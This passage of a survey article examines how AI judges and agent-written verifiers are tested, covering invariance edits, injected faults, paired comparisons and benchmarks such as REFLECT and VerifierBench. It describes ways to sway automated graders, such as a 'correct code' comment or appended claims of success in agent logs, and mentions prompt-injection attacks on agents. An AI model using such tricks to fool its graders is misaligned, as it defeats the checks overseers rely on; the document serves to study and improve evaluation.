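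These are the results for two of the judges on Python programs, as percentages:

| Edit | GPT-4o: correct accepted | GPT-4o: wrong rejected | Llama 3.1 70B: correct accepted | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 83.5 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 | 83.3 | 58.1 |
| Expert author | 84.6 | 60.8 | 46.2 | 83.5 |
| Random long names | 87.3 | 55.4 | 50.0 | 81.9 |
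| Misdescribed task | 60.5 | 82.5 | 24.5 | 93.0 |
| Beginner author | 79.6 | 71.0 | 49.5 | 84.9 |
| Unused function | 77.7 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 82.8 |

The comment "correct code" made every judge more lenient in every language. Long random names usually did too, even though they make a program harder for a person to read. Misdescribing the task almost always made judges stricter, by about as much as "correct code" made them more lenient. In one example, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and used it to justify failing a correct program. The comment about a beginner also made judges stricter in most cases. A single unused function made them neither consistently stricter nor consistently more lenient.

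Balanced accuracy hides most of these shifts in verdicts. For GPT-4o on Python, it is 73.9% without an edit, 71.6% with the "correct code" comment and 71.5% with the comment that misdescribes the task. The two comments pushed verdicts in opposite directions, but each raised accuracy on one class by nearly as much as it lowered accuracy on the other. For Llama 3.1 70B, the "correct code" comment even raised balanced accuracy from 66.3% to 70.7%, because this judge was far too strict without the comment and became more lenient for a reason unrelated to the code.

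Moon and colleagues report these effects as changes in accuracy, not as flip rates. A net change gives only a minimum for the number of flips, since opposite flips cancel. For example, the long names changed GPT-4o's acceptance of correct C++ programs by 0.4 points, which could mean almost no flips or many in both directions. Noise is less of a concern, because they averaged three runs for the commercial models and the Llama models gave the same output every time.

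Moon and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not necessarily more robust. The misdescribed task shifted accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o mini, and by 19.1 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 11.7 for the 8-billion-parameter one. But the smaller Llama accepted only 12% of correct Python programs before any edit, so its acceptance rate could fall by at most 12 points, and it fell by 10. With "correct code", which left plenty of room for a shift, the smaller Llama shifted more than the larger one. This evidence is not enough to tell whether scale improves robustness, and all six models are now old.

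The researchers also varied the size of each edit, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. One-letter names made the judge slightly stricter, while names of two or more letters made it increasingly lenient as they grew longer. Adding eight unused functions raised its acceptance of correct programs from 79.7% to 89.3% and lowered its rejection of wrong ones from 63.5% to 46.7%. The added functions also made the programs several times longer, so length alone may explain these changes.

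Asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict roughly halved the average shift on wrong programs but reduced it only slightly on correct ones. The judge reasoned about the tests without running them, and its accuracy on unedited code fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. A judge that could run its tests might do much better.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, released their harness in March 2026 so that developers could run such tests on their own judges. It changes the layout of an answer, paraphrases it, lengthens or shortens it, and submits identical copies to measure noise. Its label-flip test rewrites the answer so that the correct verdict reverses. The researchers used it to test four judges on four benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and a person reviewed the results.

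FORTRESS and HarmBench ask whether a model's answer is harmful, while Persuade asks for a score from 1 to 6 for a school essay. The average scores of the four judges were as follows, in per cent:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Three layout changes | 72.5 to 82.5 | 50.0 to 61.7 | 35.0 to 52.5 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
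| Longer version | 65.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| Label flip | 50.0 | 63.3 | not run |

Each score is the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdict on the original and the altered copy gets a lower score even though its verdict did not change.

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes hurt the judges' performance more than paraphrases do. The HarmBench results support this, since all three layout scores, but not the paraphrase score, are below the score for identical copies. On FORTRESS, however, paraphrasing hurt performance much more than layout changes did. On Persuade, the judges matched the expected score for only 37.5% of unchanged essays, so the similar figures after layout changes are not evidence that layout mattered.

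The samples are also very small. The researchers selected ten items from each of these three benchmarks to limit cost and manual review. A judge that is right on five of ten items could have a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81% (95% confidence interval). Even a judge that never flipped in ten pairs could have a true flip rate as high as about 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take roughly 300 pairs without a flip. Pooling the four judges helps less than it seems to, because all four graded the same items. Ten items are enough to reveal a gross failure but not to rank judges or edits.

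On FORTRESS, the judges handled most layout changes well but gave the right verdict on only half of the reversed answers in the label-flip test.

For the fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the harness edits logs of agents carrying out multi-step tasks. One model plans the changes and another rewrites the agent's messages one by one, taking earlier changes into account. Half of the tests insert a violation of the rubric, and the other half edit a log to comply with it. People had to correct 14 of the 16 logs with inserted violations, mainly because the model's safety training interfered with writing them, but only 2 of the 16 logs edited to comply.

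GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12 of the improved logs correctly, and the other three judges got 15 each. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore leaned towards accepting too much and Gemini 2.5 Pro towards rejecting too much, although each difference comes from three logs.

### Condensed logs and appended claims

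Agent logs can run to many pages, so developers have reason to shorten them before grading. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who developed RAS-Eval, a framework for checking agent security, tested whether shortening the logs affects the verdict. They took logs from 800 tasks in which an agent faced an attack, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether the agent had completed its task and whether the attack had succeeded. Depending on the set-up, it either received all the material in a single prompt or worked as an agent that could inspect a restored copy of the environment.

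The researchers made four edits that did not change what the agent had done. In one, a language model condensed the log, and in another, they deleted the agent's written reasoning. In the other two, they added a sentence to the agent's final answer, claiming either that the run had gone well and securely or that it had not.

| Edit | Prompt judge: task labels changed | Prompt judge: security labels changed | Agent judge: task labels changed | Agent judge: security labels changed |
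|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed log | 21.5% | 11.9% | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| Reasoning removed | 16.6% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Claim of success added | 16.0% | 10.1% | 13.9% | 15.9% |
| Claim of failure added | 17.5% | 10.5% | 16.1% | 16.8% |

These rates are high, but the experiment did not measure how often labels flip when the judge sees the same input again, and the direction of the flips suggests that much of the change is noise. After the claim of success, the prompt judge changed 16% of its task labels, but the share of tasks it labeled complete only fell from 42.4% to 40.0%, so most of the flips must have cancelled out. The claim of failure raised the share to 44.5%. Both shifts are the opposite of what we would expect if the claims had swayed the judge.

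One result is much harder to attribute to noise. When the attack was malicious code hidden in a tool, condensing the log raised the share of runs the agent judge labelled successful attacks from 10.0% to 33.5%. The judge changed 34% of its labels, mostly in that direction. The new labels were probably more accurate, because a program that checked the recorded actions and the environment's state against formal rules found a successful attack in 99% of these runs. Like Llama 3.1 70B with the comment "correct code", the judge failed the invariance test while moving closer to the right answers.

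Fu and colleagues report no flips for their rule-checking program. None were possible, because the program reads only the recorded events and the environment, which the edits did not change. This makes the program consistent, but it does not show whether the rules are right.

Condensing a log is also less clearly harmless than renaming a variable. The agent's actions stay the same, but the summary can omit the command that decides the verdict, so a changed verdict may be a reasonable response to missing evidence. The added claims can also affect correctness, because a false claim of success in the final answer makes the solution incorrect if the rubric requires the agent to report its work honestly.

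## Changes that make a correct solution wrong

A discrimination test, like an invariance test, starts from a solution that the tester knows is correct. The tester breaks one requirement and changes nothing else, so the edited copy is wrong but looks as good as the original, and a judge that relies on appearance will pass both.

One small edit to the duplicate-removal loop is enough:

```python
def remove_duplicates(xs):
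    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out[-1:]:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The five added characters, `[-1:]`, limit the comparison to the last element kept. The function now drops a duplicate only if it directly follows an equal element, so it returns `[1, 2, 1]` unchanged instead of `[1, 2]`. It still gives the right result on `[1, 1, 2, 3]` and on `[1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 3, 3, 4]`, the list that exposed the version with a set, because equal numbers are adjacent in both. To catch the fault, a judge has to work out what the condition does or run the code on a list whose duplicates are not adjacent.

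### From mutation testing to testing judges

Programmers have long used such edits to find gaps in test suites. In mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in 1978, a tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A test suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the surviving mutants show what the tests don't check. To test a judge, the tester uses it in place of the test suite. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) does this with class diagrams, which show the kinds of objects in a software system and how they relate.

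Some mutants are useless for this purpose. Deleting the word `not` from the original loop makes the function always return an empty list, which almost any test would catch. Replacing `out.append(x)` with `out += [x]` doesn't change the function's behaviour, so that copy belongs in an invariance test.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) filters out both kinds automatically. A language model receives a problem and a correct program, and writes a copy of the program with a subtle bug. The copy counts as a verified fault only if it keeps the function's name and inputs, passes a basic set of tests and fails at least one test in a larger hidden set. The `out[-1:]` version would qualify if equal elements were always adjacent in the basic tests' inputs.

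*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan et al., 2024) applies this approach to language-model judges with a benchmark called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote its answers to introduce 22 kinds of error. One kind uses a wrong formula, such as 2π*r* for the area of a circle. Another keeps the correct working and changes only the final result. Students compared every rewrite with its original to identify failed attempts and harmless changes. Of the 2,400 edited answers, 1,884 contain an error and 516 are harmless controls.

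On average, the five judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time, although they did better when they had a reference answer. Sometimes a judge described the error correctly in its explanation but didn't lower the score. The models are from 2024, so the rates are of historical interest, but a tester should still compare a judge's explanations with its scores.

### Counting pairs

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which injects faults into the records of clinical agents, has judges grade the clean copy as well as the faulty one. Its measure credits a judge only for the failures that the fault itself causes:

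Δ = (pairs in which it fails only the faulty copy − pairs in which it fails only the clean copy) / all pairs

Each pair contains one correct and one wrong copy, so Δ equals Youden's J, and a judge that marks every copy wrong scores 0.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 500 medical conversations, each with one criterion for a good reply. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one reply to meet the criterion and another to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, graded both, which gave 493 usable pairs:

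| Verdicts on the two replies | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the good reply, fails the bad one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Fails the good reply, passes the bad one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passes both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Fails both | 112 | 22.7% |

The verdicts differed in 274 pairs, but in 88 of these, almost a third, the judge accepted the wrong solution and rejected the correct one. Δ is (186 − 88) / 493, or about 0.20, equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 60%. A coin toss would put about a quarter of the pairs in each row and give a Δ of 0, so this judge is only a little better than chance.

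The pairs themselves may partly explain the result. Mistral-7B wrote the two replies separately, so they can differ in much more than the criterion, and a model of that size may not always have produced the requested violation. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but they accept that construction errors and ambiguous criteria may have contributed. The judge is also small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

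A judge can also miss an error because it never receives the relevant information. Suppose a tester replaces a formula in a workbook with its current value, and the judge receives only the displayed values. The judge's input is the same for both copies, so its expected Δ is 0 however capable the model is. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* calls such faults view-blind. Missing them shows a limit of the judge's set-up, so a tester who wants to measure its reasoning should count them separately.

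### What makes a good injected error

An injected error should break one requirement and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. If the edit also shortens the answer or disturbs its formatting, a judge may fail the answer for that reason and get credit for finding the error. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares faults written by a language model with rule-based ones in the cloud software OpenStack, suggests asking the model for a single change in meaning and telling it to avoid unrelated rewrites. It also recommends checking that the faulty code runs during the test and has an observable effect. In a financial workbook, even a single edit can change the value of every formula that depends on the edited cell.

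Side effects can also turn up outside the solution. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, altered biological datasets to test whether AI agents would follow the changed evidence. During development, one agent read an old file name in the header of a compressed file and discovered that two items had been swapped. Zhang and Li now use the same program to write every version, including the original.

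The tester must also be certain that the edit violates the requirement. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses a simple program to damage a good answer, then labels the original as better without asking a person. KC points out that this label is valid only if the edit makes the answer strictly worse. Some of the edits may not always do so. Shuffling sentences does little harm to a list of unrelated tips, and corrupting numbers leaves an answer without numbers unchanged.

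An obvious error tests very little. A worse copy that looks better than the original is more useful, because a judge that relies on appearance will prefer it. One of KC's edits produces such a copy by adding repeated sentences, which make the answer look more thorough. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi, although each set comes from only ten original answers. KC also lists nine edits for agent runs, including wrong tool arguments, invented tool calls and missing steps, but reports results only for text.

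Finally, the tester has to confirm that the original lacked the fault. If both copies violate the requirement, a judge that fails both is right, but the pair counts against it. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked a quarter of their original answers and argued that the answers' quality was not critical, because the test only measured whether the score fell after the edit. This is reasonable when the judge can still lower the original's score, but it doesn't work for pass-or-fail verdicts if the original has already failed.

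### Errors of different sizes

A judge may notice that something is wrong without its score reflecting how much is wrong. In *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this with workflows, which are plans that list a task's steps and their required order. They made nine edited variants of each of 4,973 reference workflows, 44,757 in total, by deleting, merging or rewording 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps.

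Only the rewording is meant to preserve meaning, so its intended score stays at 1. For deletions, the intended score is the share of steps that remain. Merging is harder to classify, because when "locate the mug in the kitchen" and "pick up the mug" become one step, both actions are still there. Kanda and colleagues still lower the intended score as much as for a deletion, because they expect each step to correspond to one tool.

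GPT-4o compared each variant with the reference workflow and scored it from 0 to 5. The table shows these scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. BLEU is a simple program that measures how many words and phrases two texts share.

| Edit and measure | 10% of steps | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted: intended score | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Deleted: GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Deleted: BLEU | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
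| Merged: GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Reworded: intended score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded: GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reworded: BLEU | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

GPT-4o penalised deleted steps but not reworded ones, as a good judge should. BLEU did not separate the two, giving about the same score when half of the steps were reworded as when 30% were deleted. But GPT-4o's score hardly fell between 30% and 50% deletion, so it would be a poor measure of how badly a workflow has deteriorated. This may be partly because the rubric gives 4 points to a workflow missing one minor step and only 2 to one missing several key steps, which leaves little room to score worse workflows lower.

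GPT-4o was right to lower the scores for merged steps if the criterion requires each step to correspond to one tool. If the workflow only has to complete the task, GPT-4o penalised valid alternatives.

The percentages are also imprecise. The median workflow has six steps and the number of edited steps is rounded up, so a "10%" deletion typically removes one step in six. Nor do the percentages reflect how much an edit matters. In one of 90 variants that the researchers checked by hand, the model had merged steps in a shipping workflow and kept the instruction to print the label but lost the instruction to send the package, which defeats the purpose of the whole workflow.

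### Errors in research agents' runs and reports

Research agents search for information over many steps and write a long report with citations. Since an open question has no single correct report, a tester can't simply compare the result with a reference. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, instead paired each run or report with a damaged copy of itself. Their benchmark, REFLECT, contains 472 pairs and 17 types of error:

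| Where the error is | Types of error | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Searches that go in circles; shallow reflection; omitted evidence; invented evidence | 140 |
| Tool use | Wrong tool; dropped constraint; wrong argument; irrelevant result; wrong source cited; fact found in no source | 132 |
| Final report | Incomplete coverage; drift off topic; bad citation; claim without evidence; false statement; poor expression; incoherence | 200 |

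A language model made each edit at a chosen step or passage. It had to keep the text fluent and leave everything else unchanged, so that length or style wouldn't reveal the error. In one report, it replaced "selenate" with "selenite", a different selenium compound. In another, it swapped two citation numbers so that each claim cited the other's source.

Software then removed pairs with no substantial change or with broken formatting. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing independently checked every remaining pair. They confirmed that the edited copy contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major failure. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Any other errors in the originals also appear in the edited copies. The researchers also matched their error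 types against failures in unedited runs, but this doesn't establish how closely the injected errors resemble real ones.

In the main experiment, a judge read each complete run or report separately and rated several qualities on a numerical scale. It succeeded only if the original received a strictly higher average than the damaged copy. These are the success rates of six of the 14 judges, in per cent:

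| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

No judge reached 55% in any of the three areas, and the judges were particularly weak at checking evidence. The best judge succeeded on only 38.0% of pairs when the reasoning omitted or invented evidence. The best judge succeeded on 51.9% when an agent made a claim that its retrieved sources didn't support. But GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of the 11 pairs in which the agent had picked the wrong tool. A judge can see a wrong tool in the call itself, but it has to compare a claim with the source to find a false citation.

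A tie counts as a failure in these percentages, so a judge that always gives both copies the same score gets 0%, while one that assigns random scores without ties gets about 50%. Qwen3-32B's 0% on reasoning therefore probably reflects ties rather than a preference for damaged work. Ties are likely when a judge rates a long report on a few coarse scales and the only error is a single wrong word. Where the rate is near 50%, some of the successes may be luck.

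Judges did better when they graded a single step or passage instead of the whole run or report. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning errors and from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports. Part of the gain comes from showing the judge where the edit is. A developer grading a new run doesn't know where the error is, so the judge would have to grade every step. Shallow reflection and drift off topic, however, were easier to detect from the whole run or report.

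Developers often use judges to choose the best of several attempts, so Wang, He and colleagues also asked judges to pick out the original from among four to seven damaged copies. Success rates fell, most sharply for complete runs. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the original has to beat every copy instead of one.

### Keeping the answer and changing the evidence

All of these tests change the work that the judge reads. Even a small edit may make the wording slightly odd, and the judge may react to that. A tester can avoid this by keeping the answer unchanged and changing the evidence that makes it right or wrong.

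*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) uses questions that a model must answer from supplied passages. In one example, the passages report that attendance in a basketball league rose by 48%. A language model rewrote them to change the figure to 35%, and another model answered the question from the altered passages. Its answer, 35%, is correct according to those passages but wrong according to the originals.

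Changing the evidence while keeping the answer fixed separates correctness from form more cleanly than editing the answer does. Both cases contain the same text, with the same length, tone and confidence, so a judge that looks only at the answer has no basis for treating them differently. If a judge's verdict changes by more than it would on a rerun, the evidence must be the reason. The test's designers also don't have to show that an edit was small enough or left no trace.

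Selvam and Ghosh ran only half of this comparison, having judges grade each answer against the original passages but not the altered ones. A judge could therefore have rejected 35% because it had memorized the true attendance figure, without using the passages. Grading the same answer against the altered passages would detect such a judge, because it would reject an answer that those passages make correct.

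The researchers built 300 sets of altered passages and used the 275 that passed five checks. The checks required the replacement to be of the right kind, change the answer, appear consistently in all the relevant passages, leave no trace of the old value and contradict the original passages. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the answers and judged them. About half of the answers adopted only the altered claim, and the judges caught the error in 84.6% of their verdicts on those answers. The judges never objected when a model ignored the altered passages and gave the original value, but there were only 14 such answers.

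The judges did much better than those in REFLECT, but their task was easier. They looked for a factual error in an answer with the relevant passages at hand, while REFLECT's judges scored long runs that might contain any of 17 types of error. The judges were also no more lenient towards their own model's errors. On the same answers, a judge using the model that wrote them caught errors at a rate 0.5 percentage points lower than the other two judges, well within the margin of error.

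Some of the apparent mistakes came from the labels, which recorded only whether an answer contained the injected error, although the judge had to report any factual error. A person reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had objected to an answer without the injected error. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, genuine error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. A tester who trusted the labels would have counted all 25 as over-rejections, but the review confirmed none.

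Reversing the criterion also keeps the answer fixed. Bagaria and colleagues took 1,000 medical conversations with replies from two models, Gemma and Llama, and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion for each. The Qwen judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of Llama's. The judge failed 82.4% of Gemma's replies under both versions. The test is fair only if the new criterion is the exact negation of the old one, because otherwise a reply can meet neither. If one criterion requires the reply to recommend a drug and the other requires it to advise against the drug, a reply that never mentions the drug should fail both.

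Zhang and Li's datasets show what happens when the evidence changes but the judge still has the old reference answer. Their agents answered 18 multiple-choice questions by analysing measurements from individual cells. One question asks which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a tendon. The reference answer is PECAM1. The researchers made three kinds of edit:

| Edit | Change to the data | What the data support |
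|---|---|---|
| Null | Shuffle the cells and genes and rename the labels | Still PECAM1 |
| Withdrawal | Delete PECAM1 | No answer |
| Flip | Swap the values of PECAM1 and another gene, PAX7 | PAX7 |

Each edit was confirmed by recalculating a statistic chosen in advance, which was how much more active each gene is in endothelial cells than in the other cells. The agents then analysed every version from scratch. In the version without PECAM1, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

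Two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, graded the runs. They received the question, the original reference answer, a shortened record of the analysis and the agent's answer, but were not told that the data might have changed. Zhang and Li calculated how often a run that followed the flipped data scored higher than one that did not, counting ties as half. A good judge would get close to 1, and a judge that ignored the difference would get 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 got 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol got 0.10, about the same as the 0.11 from a program that only compared answers with the reference.

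Under the standard instructions, both judges usually gave the higher score to the agent that repeated the reference answer, even though the data no longer supported it. When Zhang and Li told them that matching the reference was not enough and asked them to grade whether the evidence supported the answer, the figures rose to 0.83 and 0.73, which shows that the judges could detect the difference.

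## Why evaluators reject valid alternatives

Zhang and Li's judges passed wrong answers because those answers matched an outdated reference. Relying on a reference can also make an evaluator fail correct work that differs from what the reference's author had in mind. Usually the evaluator requires something the task does not, such as a function name, tool or rounded figure that happened to appear in the reference solution.

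### Tests written for one fix

Software developers unintentionally write tests that depend on the details of one fix. These tests do no harm inside the project, which needs only that fix, but a benchmark that reuses them to judge other fixes can reject correct ones.

When OpenAI announced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it listed "overly specific" unit tests among the faults of the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed free of such faults.

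In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found that many faults remained. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests enforce implementation details and so reject working fixes written differently. OpenAI calls these tests narrow, and one example is the task whose tests import `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests are too wide because they check for functions that aren't in the description. A further 5.1% have serious flaws that fit neither group.

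One of the wide tests belongs to a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The task description covers one bug, in which a function misses one root of an equation. The original contribution fixed that bug and two others in the same function, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Narrow and wide tests need different repairs. A narrow test rejects a solution because of how it is implemented, so the author should rewrite the test to check only behaviour. A wide test may check behaviour correctly, but it checks for something nobody requested, so the author has to remove the test or add the missing requirement to the description.

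The narrow tests affect about 49 problems, or a tenth of the benchmark. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the audit left out 362 problems. But o3 could solve those problems, so their tests are less likely to reject correct work.

SWE-Bench Pro has the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail. OpenAI's automated pipeline flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken and its human reviewers flagged 249. The Decoder reports that the two agreed in 74% of cases.

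### Verifiers written by agents

An agent that has never seen the reference solution can't copy details from it, so it might write a fairer verifier. Yin and colleagues tested this with VerifierBench, released in October 2026. An agent receives the same instruction and environment as someone solving the task, and writes a program that returns pass or fail for any solution. The researchers then run the program on hidden cases.

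The 222 tasks come from six existing agent benchmarks. In 95 tasks the verifier checks calls to tools, in 80 it checks an interaction or the state it leaves behind, such as the orders in a shop's database, and in 47 it checks a change to a software project. There are 4,993 hidden cases:

| Kind of case | Correct verdict | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | 222 |
| Cosmetic variant, such as different formatting | pass | 840 |
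| Alternative implementation or path | pass | 504 |
| Ordinary error, such as a missing step or a wrong value | fail | 2,629 |
| Attack on the verifier | fail | 798 |

Nineteen models wrote verifiers in the same harness, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. Every model did worse on valid solutions than on invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest Youden's J, a score that combines the two rates, at 62.1 out of 100.

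Each model wrote only one verifier per task, so small differences in rank mean little. Scores also depend heavily on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, while GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex.

Crashes and timeouts count as failures to accept, although they are not really rejections. They account for a small share of these failures for most models, but 43% of the valid solutions that DeepSeek V4 Pro's verifiers didn't accept had received no usable verdict.

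The verifiers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tool-call tasks, averaged over the models, but only 40.2% on code tasks and 27.7% on state tasks. They rejected between 85% and 91% of invalid solutions on each type of task. A verifier for a state task often has to replay the agent's actions before it can check the result, so it may have more ways to fail.

It would be natural to conclude that the verifiers recognise the standard solution and stumble over unusual ones. The counts for each kind of valid case, converted here to the percentage accepted, don't support that:

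| Model | Reference | Cosmetic variants | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.2 | 55.5 | 57.9 |
| All 19 models | 53.8 | 54.6 | 49.5 |

For most models, the verifiers accepted valid alternatives less often than the reference solution, and the gap is large for GPT-6 Astra. Some of this gap may arise because the alternatives are spread differently over easy and hard tasks. But the verifiers also failed to accept the reference almost half the time. The agents that wrote them had never seen the reference and built each verifier around their own idea of a solution, so the reference was also an alternative to the solution they had in mind.

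### Verifiers that reject everything

Most of the wrong rejections come from verifiers that reject every case of their task, valid or invalid. In the detailed records for nine of the models, these verifiers account for 87.9% to 96.0% of the valid solutions rejected.

They also make the other verifiers look stricter than they are. A verifier that fails everything accepts 0% of valid solutions and rejects 100% of invalid ones, so it lowers one average and raises the other. In a separate run with GPT-6 Astra, 75 of the 222 verifiers failed everything. Over all tasks, the verifiers accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones. For the other 147 tasks, this gives

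valid solutions accepted = 64.0 × 222 / 147 ≈ 97%

invalid solutions rejected = (95.0 × 222 − 100 × 75) / 147 ≈ 92%

On these tasks, the verifiers were slightly better at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work, so GPT-6 Astra's verifiers are not generally too strict. About a third of them are useless, and most of the rest are good. This is easier to handle than general strictness, because a developer can find a verifier that rejects everything by running it on one known correct solution.

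A banking task shows how a single condition can have this effect. The customer-service agent has to submit a card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. It may also look up the customer's past disputes, a read-only query that changes nothing.

GPT-6 Astra, working in Claude Code, wrote a verifier that failed any solution that called a tool outside an allowlist. The sensible aim was to fail agents that make unrelated changes to a customer's account, but the allowlist omitted the dispute query, which is in the task's public list of tools. All nine valid solutions among the hidden cases use that query, and the verifier rejected them for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" before replaying any actions.

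The agent had tried to test its verifier, but its own example of a correct solution didn't include the dispute query either, so the test could not have revealed the omission. The example also failed because the agent had used up its allowed runs in the environment, so the verifier could no longer replay anything. In its final message, the agent acknowledged it had not confirmed that a correct solution passes.

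### Conditions that the task does not contain

Yin and colleagues examined the code of selected GPT-6 Astra verifiers and traced the failures of 16 of them, covering 12 tasks, to conditions that the tasks don't contain. The first three rows below come from those 16, and the last two from verifiers by Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6-Sol.

| What the verifier demanded | Valid solutions it rejected |
|---|---|
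| Only tools on its allowlist | Runs that include a permitted read-only query |
| No changes to any file called `__init__.py` | Fixes to an ordinary source file in Django, a web framework, that has this name |
| Three office items, identified by a list of keywords | Orders in which one of the three items is headphones |
| An optional setting written out in full | Calls that omit the setting and therefore get the same value by default |
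| Calls whose original text is valid JSON, a common data format | The same calls written in Python style |

Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so they don't show how common each kind is. They do show that many of the conditions began as reasonable precautions. The ban on `__init__.py`, for instance, was part of a rule to stop a patch from interfering with the tests, but the verifier with that ban accepted none of the four valid patches. For the same Django task, GPT-6 Astra wrote another verifier in Claude Code that protected the test files directly and allowed changes to ordinary source files. It accepted all four valid patches and still rejected all ten invalid ones.

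A verifier can also depend on a single way of calculating the expected result. In one task, a customer wants to exchange earbuds. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a verifier that replays a sequence of calls meant to perform the exchange, then compares the result with the solution's final state. The model had never run that sequence successfully. When the researchers ran the verifier, it had no usable state for comparison and rejected all nine valid solutions. In Claude Code, the same model first carried out the exchange and saved the resulting state, and its verifier accepted all nine. Both verifiers rejected all eight invalid solutions.

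The agents' own tests missed the 16 faults in two ways. For eight verifiers, as in the banking task, no correct solution ever passed during testing. For the other eight, the tests went as planned, but every correct example happened to satisfy the unnecessary condition. In the Django task, the agent's example of a correct patch changed `query.py`. The agent fixed several technical problems until this patch passed and a wrong one failed, but the tests never triggered the ban on `__init__.py`.

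The agent needed an invariance test that changed something the task leaves open, such as the file in which the fix is made. More tests of the kind it already had would not have helped. Wrong solutions don't expose this kind of faulty condition either, because a verifier that rejects a wrong patch for a bad reason still gives the correct verdict. Yin and colleagues recommend deriving invariance tests from the task's requirements, but have not measured how much they help.

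Higher reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's J, which rose by 0.5 points in one harness and fell by 1.3 in the other. One reason may be that the agents used up their 20 permitted runs on exploration. In the common harness, they exceeded the limit on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, the high-effort agents exceeded the limit before writing the first version of the verifier, so they had no runs left to test it.

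### Three trivial evaluators

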